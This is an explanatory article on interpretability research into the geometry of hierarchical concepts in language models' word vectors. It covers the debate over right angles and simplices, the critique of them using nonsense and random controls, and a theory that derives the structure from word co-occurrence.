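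## The same shapes from made-up categories

Five other researchers, including Golechha and Bushnaq, ran Park and colleagues' code on meaningless categories and got much the same pictures. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they argued that neither the right angles nor the simplices reveal anything about how a trained model arranges its concepts. The abstract calls both results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". This work began as posts in 2024 and then appeared in the blog track of ICLR 2025, the machine-learning conference that also published the paper it criticises. The critique applies much better to some of Park and colleagues' claims than to others.

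### Emotions, nonsense and an untrained matrix

In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues kept the original code and settings and changed only the inputs. They asked ChatGPT for two sets of words, which the paper prints in part. One set covers six emotions: joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The other has five categories of about 100 unrelated words each. One category, "random 1", includes toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. In a third test, they kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, as in a model before training.

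Plots of the nonsense words and random vectors showed the same right angles and simplices as plots of the animals. The emotion words also gave right angles, even for joy and sadness, which Golechha and colleagues had expected to point in opposite directions.

The random vectors are the best of these controls because they have no meaning. The nonsense words are a weaker control because nearly all the printed examples are concrete objects or animals. Their vectors may well have something in common, so the set of all nonsense words could be a real category with arbitrary subdivisions. The emotion words are hardly a control for hierarchy, because sadness is a kind of emotion and Park and colleagues' theory therefore predicts a right angle between "emotion" and sadness − emotion.

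The plots are also weak evidence for either side. A commenter on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* pointed out that the mammal words help determine both the animal axis and the mammal axis, so they will score high on both. The same is true of "random 1" and the set of all nonsense words. The commenter also noticed that the code seems to remove the mammal vector's component along the animal vector before using the mammal vector as the vertical axis. If so, the two axes are perpendicular by construction, and the theory's right angle would appear only in the position of the mammal vector's tip, which should be directly above the tip of the animal vector.

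### Why any categories form a simplex

The argument about simplices concerns the convex hull of a set of points, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. The hull of three points is a triangle, and the hull of four is usually a tetrahedron. In high dimensions, a random point almost never falls inside the hull of a few others.

A random point is less likely to fall inside the hull of other random points as the number of dimensions grows. The chance is 33% with two other points on a line segment, 7% with three in a disc and 1.3% with four in a ball. In 2,048 dimensions, the hull of five category vectors is only four-dimensional, so it has no volume and a further random vector has no chance of falling inside it. Golechha and colleagues add that even with more categories than dimensions, the hull would be likely to contain another vector only if the number of categories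 were enormous.

This condition isn't quite enough to guarantee a simplex. A square meets it, since no corner lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, but a square is not a simplex. Random vectors almost never line up in this way either.

The objection is therefore right that finding a simplex can't show that a category is natural. Park and colleagues proved that categories form a simplex if the model can set their probabilities freely, but they did not prove the converse. Their example of an unnatural category is dog, sandwich and running.

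Park, the first author of the criticised paper, replied in a public comment that its contribution was to give concept vectors a length. Shapes such as simplices then follow from the definition. He added that the theory also predicts that the words of each category should concentrate at the simplex's corners, although in practice they are somewhat dispersed.

The published plot of animals can't be used to test this stronger prediction, because it shows the same words that Park and colleagues used to estimate the corners. With about 100 words and 2,048 dimensions, the fit can bring even nonsense words close together. The held-out words in Gemma provide a better test. They scored close to the predicted value, but no longer did when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors.

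The size of the simplex would also be more informative than its existence. Suppose each category has 100 words with vectors of length one, and the average of those vectors is the category's corner of the simplex. If the vectors are all at right angles to each other, the average has a length of 0.1. If every pair has a cosine of just 0.1, the average has a length of 0.33. Real categories should therefore form much larger simplices than made-up ones.

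### What whitening does to angles

Golechha and colleagues' other argument is that whitening makes almost all vectors almost orthogonal, whatever the words mean.

If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make its token vectors exactly orthogonal, apart from a small correction for subtracting their mean. The vectors' original positions would then not affect the angles between them. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so its vectors can't all be orthogonal. For this case, Golechha and colleagues use the rule that random directions in n dimensions have cosines of about 1/√n, or 0.022 for Gemma.

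A more exact argument supports them. After whitening, the n dimensions are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The average squared dot product over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself, is therefore n, and so is the average squared length. If the vectors are equally long, the typical cosine is then 1/√n, even if the original vectors were far from random. No arrangement of so many equally long vectors in 2,048 dimensions has a lower average squared cosine.

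However, this result concerns the average over about 33 billion pairs, and a category of 200 animal words contains fewer than 20,000 of them. Even if every pair in the category had a cosine of 0.3, they would contribute only about 0.01% of the total. Whitening therefore makes unrelated words nearly orthogonal, as the nonsense categories show, but related words can still stay close together.

### Bleggs, rubes and lants

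Golechha and colleagues use made-up categories to show how a right angle between a parent and a child can arise without meaning. Their dictionary has six tokens, the letters a to f, in six dimensions. After whitening, the token vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. The tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and d, e and f are "rubes". The bleggs are divided further into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c).

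Take each concept vector to be the average of its tokens, so that blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and lant = a. Then

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The first 1/3 is the dot product of a with the blegg average, and the second is the average's squared length, 3 × (1/3)². The parent is therefore at right angles to child − parent, as the theory requires of a real hierarchy. In the post, the vectors are sums, with blegg = a + b + c. The dot product is then 1 − 3 = −2, so the first right angle it claims doesn't hold as written. Averages are better because they are closer to Park and colleagues' estimates.

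Subtracting the mean doesn't change the result. It leaves the six vectors in a five-dimensional space, where any two have a cosine of −1/5. Both terms fall from 1/3 to 1/5 and still cancel.

The example also shows what the right angle depends on. The token a is part of the blegg average, and the angle changes if it is not:

| Parent used for lant | Parent vector | Dot product with lant − parent | Cosine |
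|---|---|---|---|
| Blegg | (a + b + c)/3 | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 | 0 |
| Rube, the wrong parent | (d + e + f)/3 | 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 | −0.50 |
| Blegg, estimated without a | (b + c)/2 | 0 − 1/2 = −1/2 | −0.58 |

Therefore, for the parent to be at right angles to child − parent, the tokens must be orthogonal and the parent's words must include the child's.

### Park's reply

Park agreed that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines" and pointed to a second version of the paper that added them. His reply makes three points about orthogonality, one for each row of the table.

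He first addressed the idea that high dimension alone produces the right angles. When the parents were random categories, the right angles disappeared, as they do when rube replaces blegg. This answers that idea, but not the objection from the nonsense experiment, where the parent was the set of all nonsense words and therefore contained the child's words.

He then conceded that containment matters, because the shuffled vectors had also given right angles. Shuffling amounts to inventing categories, such as a child category {dog, sandwich, running} whose parent adds France, scientist and diamond. The paper now includes a proof for random vectors that generalizes the blegg calculation.

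This concession is important because Park and colleagues define one concept as subordinate to another if all its tokens also belong to the other. An arbitrary group such as dog, sandwich and running therefore counts as a proper child category. Park and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, but say they are mainly interested in natural semantic hierarchy. Their definition covers both natural and arbitrary categories, so the experiments have to distinguish them.

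Park's last point is the strongest. When he and his colleagues estimated the parent and child vectors from separate 70% samples of their words, only the real vectors kept their right angles. They report the same pattern for another predicted right angle, between the step from grandparent to parent and the step from parent to child.

This test is milder than removing a from blegg because, on average, 70% of the words in the child's sample are also in the parent's. A stricter test would use separate words for each. Suppose 50 of 200 animal words are mammals, and researchers use half the words in each group to estimate "mammal" and the other half to estimate "animal". Random vectors would then give a cosine of −0.45, so a real hierarchy whose cosine stayed near zero would stand out more clearly.

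Shared words therefore can't fully explain the right angles in Gemma. Golechha and colleagues had suggested that cosines would need to be clearly smaller than about 1/√n to stand out from the default. That standard suits two unrelated vectors, but when a parent and child share no words, the default cosine between parent and child − parent is well below zero, so a cosine near zero is informative.

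The theory also predicts that "animal" and animal − plant are both at right angles to bird − mammal. These angles are much weaker evidence, since made-up categories produce them even without shared words. If we estimate blegg from c alone, its dot product with lant − nant is c · (a − b), which is still zero, so splitting the words can't show whether the right angles come from meaning or chance.

### A parent made of unrelated categories

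Even the split samples don't test a hierarchy in which the lower categories are real and only the parent is invented, such as one consisting of mammals, furniture, colours and sports. Shuffling destroys the categories at every level, so no group of words has a stable average.

Suppose the four categories are equally large and tightly clustered around centres at right angles to each other, each with squared length D. The average for the invented parent is a quarter of the sum of the centres. Its dot products with the mammal centre and with itself are both D/4, so the parent is at right angles to mammal − parent. Because the clusters are tight, estimating the averages from different words barely changes them, so this meaningless hierarchy would pass the split test.

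The test therefore shows that the words in a category have something in common beyond chance. It doesn't show that the parent is a natural concept, or that the model has arranged the levels of a taxonomy at right angles. It also leaves open whether what the words share comes from text statistics, as *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* proposes.

Leaving out an entire branch would give better evidence for a natural parent. One could estimate "animal" without any fish words and check whether fish score high on it. They should if animals share a direction, whereas furniture should not score high on a vector estimated from mammals, colours and sports. Sakata and colleagues used separate branches in this way for their maps in the middle layers. The high cosines between sibling categories in Gemma, such as mammal and bird, are also evidence for a natural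 parent, because the cosines between the four centres in the invented example are zero.

### Should joy be the opposite of sadness?

Golechha and colleagues also expected joy words to have negative values on the sadness axis, since joy and sadness are opposites, but in their plot the words clustered around zero. They argue that a transformation that makes opposites look orthogonal breaks the link between directions and concepts, and makes it impossible to steer a model in both directions.

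Park replied that the critique's plot contained no information about the joy vector, because it used only the vectors for sadness and for all emotions to plot the words. He estimated the joy vector from the critique's word lists and found a cosine of 0.2246 between joy and sadness, and of 0.6818 between sadness and sadness − joy. A caption in the critique had stated that sadness was at right angles to sadness − joy, but the second cosine corresponds to an angle of about 47°. If joy and sadness were orthogonal and of equal length, that angle would be 45°, with a cosine of 0.707, so 0.6818 is close to what one would expect if the two vectors were nearly unrelated. The theory doesn't predict a right angle between sadness and sadness − joy, because joy is not a kind of sadness.

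The cosine between joy and sadness is 0.2246, about ten times the typical cosine between random directions in 2,048 dimensions. The two are therefore somewhat similar, as sibling categories in WordNet tend to be, rather than orthogonal or opposite. Both consist of emotion words, which differ from most of the vocabulary in the same way. This result doesn't fit either side's expectation very well.

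Whether two vectors look opposite depends on the point they are measured from. Suppose joy is at (5, 4) and sadness is at (5, −4), where the first coordinate stands for emotion. Measured from the origin, which is the average of the vocabulary, their cosine is 9/41, or 0.22. Measured from their midpoint, (5, 0), it is −1. Any two distinct points have a cosine of −1 when measured from their midpoint, so this alone isn't evidence that the model treats joy and sadness as opposites. A fairer test would measure all six emotions from their common average. If they were evenly spread, every pair would have a cosine of −0.2, so a clearly lower value for joy and sadness would suggest that the model treats them as opposites.

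Under Park and colleagues' definition, joy words should score zero on the sadness axis, because adding the sadness vector should make sad words more likely without changing the relative odds of all other words. If joy words had negative scores, adding the vector would also make "bliss" less likely relative to "table".

This affects steering. Suppose the next word is joyful with probability 0.1, sad with 0.3 and neutral with 0.6. Subtracting enough of an ideal sadness vector to divide the weight of the sad words by three gives probabilities of 0.125, 0.125 and 0.75. The text becomes less sad, but the odds of joyful over neutral words don't change. Raising those odds requires adding joy − sadness instead. If that triples the weight of the joyful words and divides the weight of the sad ones by three, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Steering both ways therefore takes a vector for the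 contrast between the two emotions, which can be added for joy or subtracted for sadness.

Park's measured cosines suggest that this would also work with the real vectors, at least for average scores. The two cosines imply that the joy vector is about 0.88 times as long as the sadness vector. If each vector is close to the average of its words, adding joy − sadness would raise the average score of the joy words by 0.58 and lower that of the sad words by 0.80, in units of the squared length of the sadness vector. Adding the sadness vector alone would raise the sad words by 1, but it would also raise the joy words by 0.20. Using it to make the model's output sadder would therefore also make joyful words slightly more likely relative to neutral ones.

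## Hierarchical structure predicted from word co-occurrence

The tests on split samples showed that words in a real category have more in common than randomly grouped words, but did not explain why. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) argue that word co-occurrence statistics are enough to explain this. Wyart also worked on the earlier theories that derive parallelograms from attributes such as gender, and circles from attributes such as the time of year. The new theory derives hierarchical structure from the relation between a word and its hypernym, such as "owl" and "bird".

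### Co-occurrence and distance in WordNet

Nava and Wyart took English Wikipedia, removed every word that WordNet does not list as a noun, and counted how often the remaining words appeared within 16 places of each other, giving more weight to closer pairs. For each pair of words i and j they then calculated

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)].

This is close to pointwise mutual information when two words appear together about as often as chance predicts, but it always lies between −2 and 2.

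They measured the distance between two words as the number of steps between them in the hierarchy. Bird and fish are two steps apart, because the path goes up to animal and down again. They sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance from 0 to 6 and found that the average of M falls roughly exponentially. The fitted curve, which they call a kernel, is

f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d).

Each further step divides the value by about 3.4. The last column of the table converts f(d) back into a rate of co-occurrence.

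| Distance d | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird and bird | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | bird and animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird and fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird and plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird and flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

So the effect is small beyond two steps. It is also an average, and the theory does not account for differences between pairs at the same distance. Distance still seems to be the right variable, because M fell with distance even among pairs whose closest common ancestor was at the same depth. The comparison holds depth fixed because words that are close in the tree also tend to share a more specific ancestor, which could have explained the decline.

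### Why the branches separate

One example is a tree of seven words. Organism is at the top and divides into animal and plant. Animal divides into bird and fish, and plant into flower and tree. If M depends only on distance, it is a 7 × 7 table whose entries are the five values above.

If we swap the two main branches, animal changes places with plant, bird with flower, and fish with tree. Every distance stays the same, so the table does too. Swapping only bird and fish also leaves it unchanged, because every other word is equally far from both.

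This symmetry determines the table's eigenvectors, which supply the coordinates of the word vectors. Consider the list that gives 1 to bird, −1 to fish and 0 to every other word. In the row for any other word, bird and fish have the same table value, so their contributions cancel and the result is 0. In bird's row the result is

f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80,

and in fish's row it is −1.80. Multiplying by the table has only rescaled the list, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. The same calculation for flower and tree gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

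To separate animals from plants, give 1 to animal, −1 to plant, b to bird and fish, −b to flower and tree, and 0 to organism. Multiplying by the table gives

- animal: [f(0) − f(2)] + 2b[f(1) − f(3)] = 1.801 + 1.047b
- bird: [f(1) − f(3)] + b[f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)] = 0.524 + 2.105b

The list is an eigenvector if the second result is b times the first. This holds for b = 0.867, and the eigenvalue is then 1.801 + 1.047 × 0.867 = 2.71. The largest eigenvalue, 3.47, belongs to a list with the same sign for all seven words:

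| Eigenvalue | organism | animal | bird | fish | plant | flower | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2.71 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The broad division between animals and plants therefore comes before the finer ones. Bird and fish have the same coordinates in the first two dimensions, and the third separates them.

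The broad division has a larger eigenvalue because more words contribute to it. If b were 0, only the words animal and plant would contribute, and the first equation would give 1.80, the same as for bird and fish. The words below them raise it to 2.71, because each is closer to the words on its own side than to those on the other. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading eigenvalue for a division never decreases up the tree if every word above the lowest level has the same number of branches. The proof does not require exponential decay. If the kernel is positive, the first eigenvector has the same sign for every word, and if the kernel falls with distance, the leading eigenvector for each division puts all the words of a branch on the same side.

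The seven-word tree has three more eigenvalues, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. The eigenvector for 1.73 separates organism from the four most specific words, and its eigenvalue is only slightly smaller than 1.80. Real counts are noisy enough to mix eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are this close, so a fair test shouldn't require each eigenvector to appear separately.

### Comparing the predicted and measured trees

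WordNet is irregular, and some of its words have several hypernyms. Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma 2B's vocabulary and assigned each noun one meaning and one parent. They then searched for subtrees in which every word above the lowest level has exactly two branches. A subtree with three levels below the top word has 15 words, and only 21 top words had enough descendants to form one. Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 subtrees for each of these top words.

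For every subtree they compared two tables of dot products, one predicted by the kernel and one measured from actual word vectors. Their measure of agreement is

g(k) = (1/k) ‖U_kᵀV_k‖²,

where the columns of U_k and V_k are the k leading eigenvectors of the measured and predicted tables. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of all the entries, which here are the cosines between measured and predicted eigenvectors. If the two sets span the same space, g(k) is 1. For a random space it averages k/15, or 0.2 for three dimensions.

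Comparing whole spaces avoids the problem of mixed eigenvectors. Suppose the measured eigenvectors were bird − fish + flower − tree and bird − fish − flower + tree. Each has a squared cosine of only 0.5 with bird − fish, so comparing the eigenvectors one by one would suggest a poor match. But together they span exactly the space the theory predicts, so g takes its maximum value.

Nava and Wyart calculated the first set of vectors from the Wikipedia counts, using the 2,048 leading eigenvectors of M instead of running word2vec. The second set was Gemma 2B's whitened unembedding vectors. Both sets agreed with the prediction much better than a baseline shuffled across the whole vocabulary.

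That baseline is easy to beat, since 15 related words will usually look different from 15 random ones. A stricter control kept the 15 vectors of each subtree and shuffled only their positions, and the real arrangement still did better. There were 144 top words that could form smaller subtrees of seven words, and for most of them the real arrangement also beat this control.

The results for Gemma are more informative than those for the Wikipedia vectors, because the kernel was fitted to the Wikipedia counts behind those vectors and not to any data from Gemma. Agreement with the Wikipedia vectors still shows that the average pattern survives the noise in individual trees.

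Neither result tightly constrains the exact form of the kernel, because replacing the exponential with the power law 1.967 · (1 + d)^(−2.153) also gave agreement above both baselines. The tests support the more general claim that similarity falls with distance in the tree, in roughly the same way for sibling branches.

The pattern also held when Nava and Wyart centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them. In that respect it is more robust than the right angles Park and colleagues measured, which largely depended on whitening.

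### Right angles without a language model

To connect their theory with those right angles, Nava and Wyart calculated vectors for their nouns from the fitted kernel and ran Park and colleagues' split-sample test on them. The cosines between the parent vector and the difference child − parent were close to zero, as they were for Gemma, but far from zero when a random category replaced the parent.

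They also shuffled the vectors among the words. This control matters most because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* showed that made-up categories can also produce right angles. Shuffling moved the cosines away from zero, so shared words alone do not explain the result. The cosines from the kernel varied more than those from Gemma.

The seven-word tree shows how these right angles can arise. Take each concept vector to be the average of its words, so that the animal concept is A = (animal + bird + fish)/3 and the bird concept is just the vector for bird. With enough dimensions, the dot product of any two word vectors equals the kernel at their distance. Then

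A · bird = (0.572 + 1.967 + 0.166)/3 = 0.902

A · A = (3 × 1.967 + 4 × 0.572 + 2 × 0.166)/9 = 0.947

The cosine between A and bird − A is −0.04, which is an angle of about 93°.

Symmetry makes each of these angles close to 90°. Averaging alone makes the dot products of child − parent with the parent cancel out across the children, but individual products could still be far from zero. If swapping the children changes nothing, the products must all be equal, so each must be zero. The angles differ slightly from 90° because the word "animal" belongs to the parent but to neither child. This is consistent with Nava and Wyart's remark that the angles in their model are not exactly 90° even without noise.

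In such a small tree, though, the result depends heavily on including bird in the animal average. If we estimate A from animal and fish alone, the cosine drops to −0.51, not much better than the −0.58 that unrelated vectors would give. The kernel falls too steeply for animal and fish to substitute for bird. Larger categories are less sensitive to any one word, so the result from separate samples is stronger evidence than this example.

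Describing these vectors as coming from "a purely co-occurrence-driven model" is too strong. Only the kernel's two numbers, 1.967 and 1.235, came from Wikipedia. The tree came from WordNet, and every pair of words at a given distance received the same dot product. The experiment therefore shows that dot products that decline steadily with distance are enough to produce the right angles, but not that real counts would also produce them, since in real counts "bird" may be unusually common near one kind of tree and rare near another. Running the same test on the vectors from the Wikipedia counts would settle this. Those vectors agreed well with the kernel in the other tests, so they would probably pass, though perhaps with larger errors.

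Distance also doesn't show which of two words is the hypernym. Bird is as far from animal as animal is from bird, and all the distances would be the same if we called fish the top of the tree. Yet *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) points out that inheriting a property depends on the "is a kind of" relation, so birds have whatever all animals have, but not the other way round. The first eigenvector gives some indication of which words are more general, but its values for organism (1) and animal (0.97) barely differ. The right-angle test relies on WordNet to determine which concept is the parent.

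### Useful for function, or driven by it?

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". They are arguing against the derivation by Park and colleagues, which started from the requirement that adding the vector for bird − fish should change which animal the model names but not whether it names an animal. The kernel produces approximately the same angles without any such requirement, so finding them in Gemma is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies.

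The comparison supports the claim in the paper's abstract that the geometry "need not reflect" a mechanism specific to hierarchies, but not the stronger claim that function plays no role. Even if word co-occurrence is sufficient to produce the geometry, the geometry in a particular model could still result from function, or from both.

The two explanations also overlap. A language model uses its unembedding vectors to predict the next token, and training changes them only in ways that improve those predictions. If "bird" and "fish" tend to follow similar text, giving them similar vectors helps the model make these predictions. Word statistics and function would be separate causes only if "function" meant something more specific, such as being able to change one concept without affecting another.

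The model may use the pattern whatever produced it, but only interventions can show whether it does. Sakata and colleagues intervened in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B with two kinds of vector for a category such as mammal. One was the average activation of the category's members, which is close to what the co-occurrence theory describes. The other came from their linear maps from child to parent. For organisms, exchanging categories changed the model's answer in 18% of cases with the averages and in 57% with the vectors from the linear maps. For people, the figures were 10% and 65%.

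The average of a category's members is therefore a poor guide to the directions that affect the model's output. This fits the view that co-occurrence explains much of the overall arrangement of concepts, but that those directions have to be found separately.

### Adding a taxonomy to the training data

All the evidence from Gemma comes from comparisons made after training. A stronger test of the statistical explanation is to change the training text and see whether the geometry changes too. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Latent Taxonomies*, using eight invented entities and invented properties. They arranged the entities in a tree with three levels of division and gave entities on the same branch the same properties. No sentence stated the categories, so a model could learn them only from which names occurred with which properties.

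They continued training Pythia and OLMo 2 models on ordinary text, with sentences about the invented entities making up about 2% to 4% of the tokens. Afterwards they clustered the activations for the eight names. The clusters reproduced the tree perfectly in OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly in Pythia 160M, which they had not done before the extra training.

The models' behaviour changed too. When a model learned a new property of one entity, it became more likely to assign the entity's closest relative that property than comparable properties from other categories. This difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the text. Given the same amount of data, larger models showed a smaller difference, possibly because they memorise individual facts more quickly.

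This is better causal evidence than the match between Gemma and the kernel, and it concerns activations in a transformer. It shows that a tree in the data can produce a tree in the model. However, clustering shows only which entities are similar, so the experiment does not test for right angles. It also does not show whether the models use the tree, since Sobotka and colleagues report no intervention on the activations, and the shared properties could have produced the clusters and the generalisation separately.

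### From word vectors to transformers

Nava and Wyart's theory, like those of parallelograms and circles, covers only vectors calculated from pairwise counts. They describe extending it to the training of transformers as an open challenge for the field. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* notes that even for networks with two layers, exact solutions for the course of training exist only in special cases. The version of Nava and Wyart's paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML is titled *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, and "representations" suits the evidence better than "models".

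The study uses only single-token nouns with one assigned meaning, which also excludes words like "bank" whose activations depend heavily on the sentence. A transformer differs most from a table of co-occurrence counts on such words.

Nava and Wyart also tested activations in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the models single names such as "Sea Turtle", without a sentence, and took the last token's activation at the middle layer. Agreement with the kernel was above the baselines but much weaker than for the unembedding vectors. They did not try other layers or prompts, so this may underestimate how much hierarchical structure the models contain.

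Unembedding vectors and activations also develop separately during training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the unembedding vectors of Pythia models across training checkpoints, using simple classifiers trained to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories, such as animals, and tested on held-out words. The categories became recognisable between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. By then, activations already contained information that did not yet show in the model's outputs, such as whether a verb should be singular or plural. If broad categories come from simple word statistics, one would expect models to learn them this early, but the paper did not test whether finer divisions appear later.

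Experiments with small transformers show that counts may not determine the final geometry either. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained them on invented languages in which each context has only one correct answer. In the simplest language, any context with a shade of red and a kind of circle had the answer "red circle", and nothing in the training target indicated that this answer was more like "red square" than "blue star". The activations still became grouped by colour and shape early in training. Some word statistics could have contributed to this grouping, because contexts for red circles and red squares contain the same shades of red.

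With further training, the grouping faded and activations for different answers moved towards being equally far apart, especially in the larger models. Because the statistics of the data had not changed, a theory based on counts alone would predict the same geometry at both stages. To explain these differences, it would also have to include the model's size and the length of its training.
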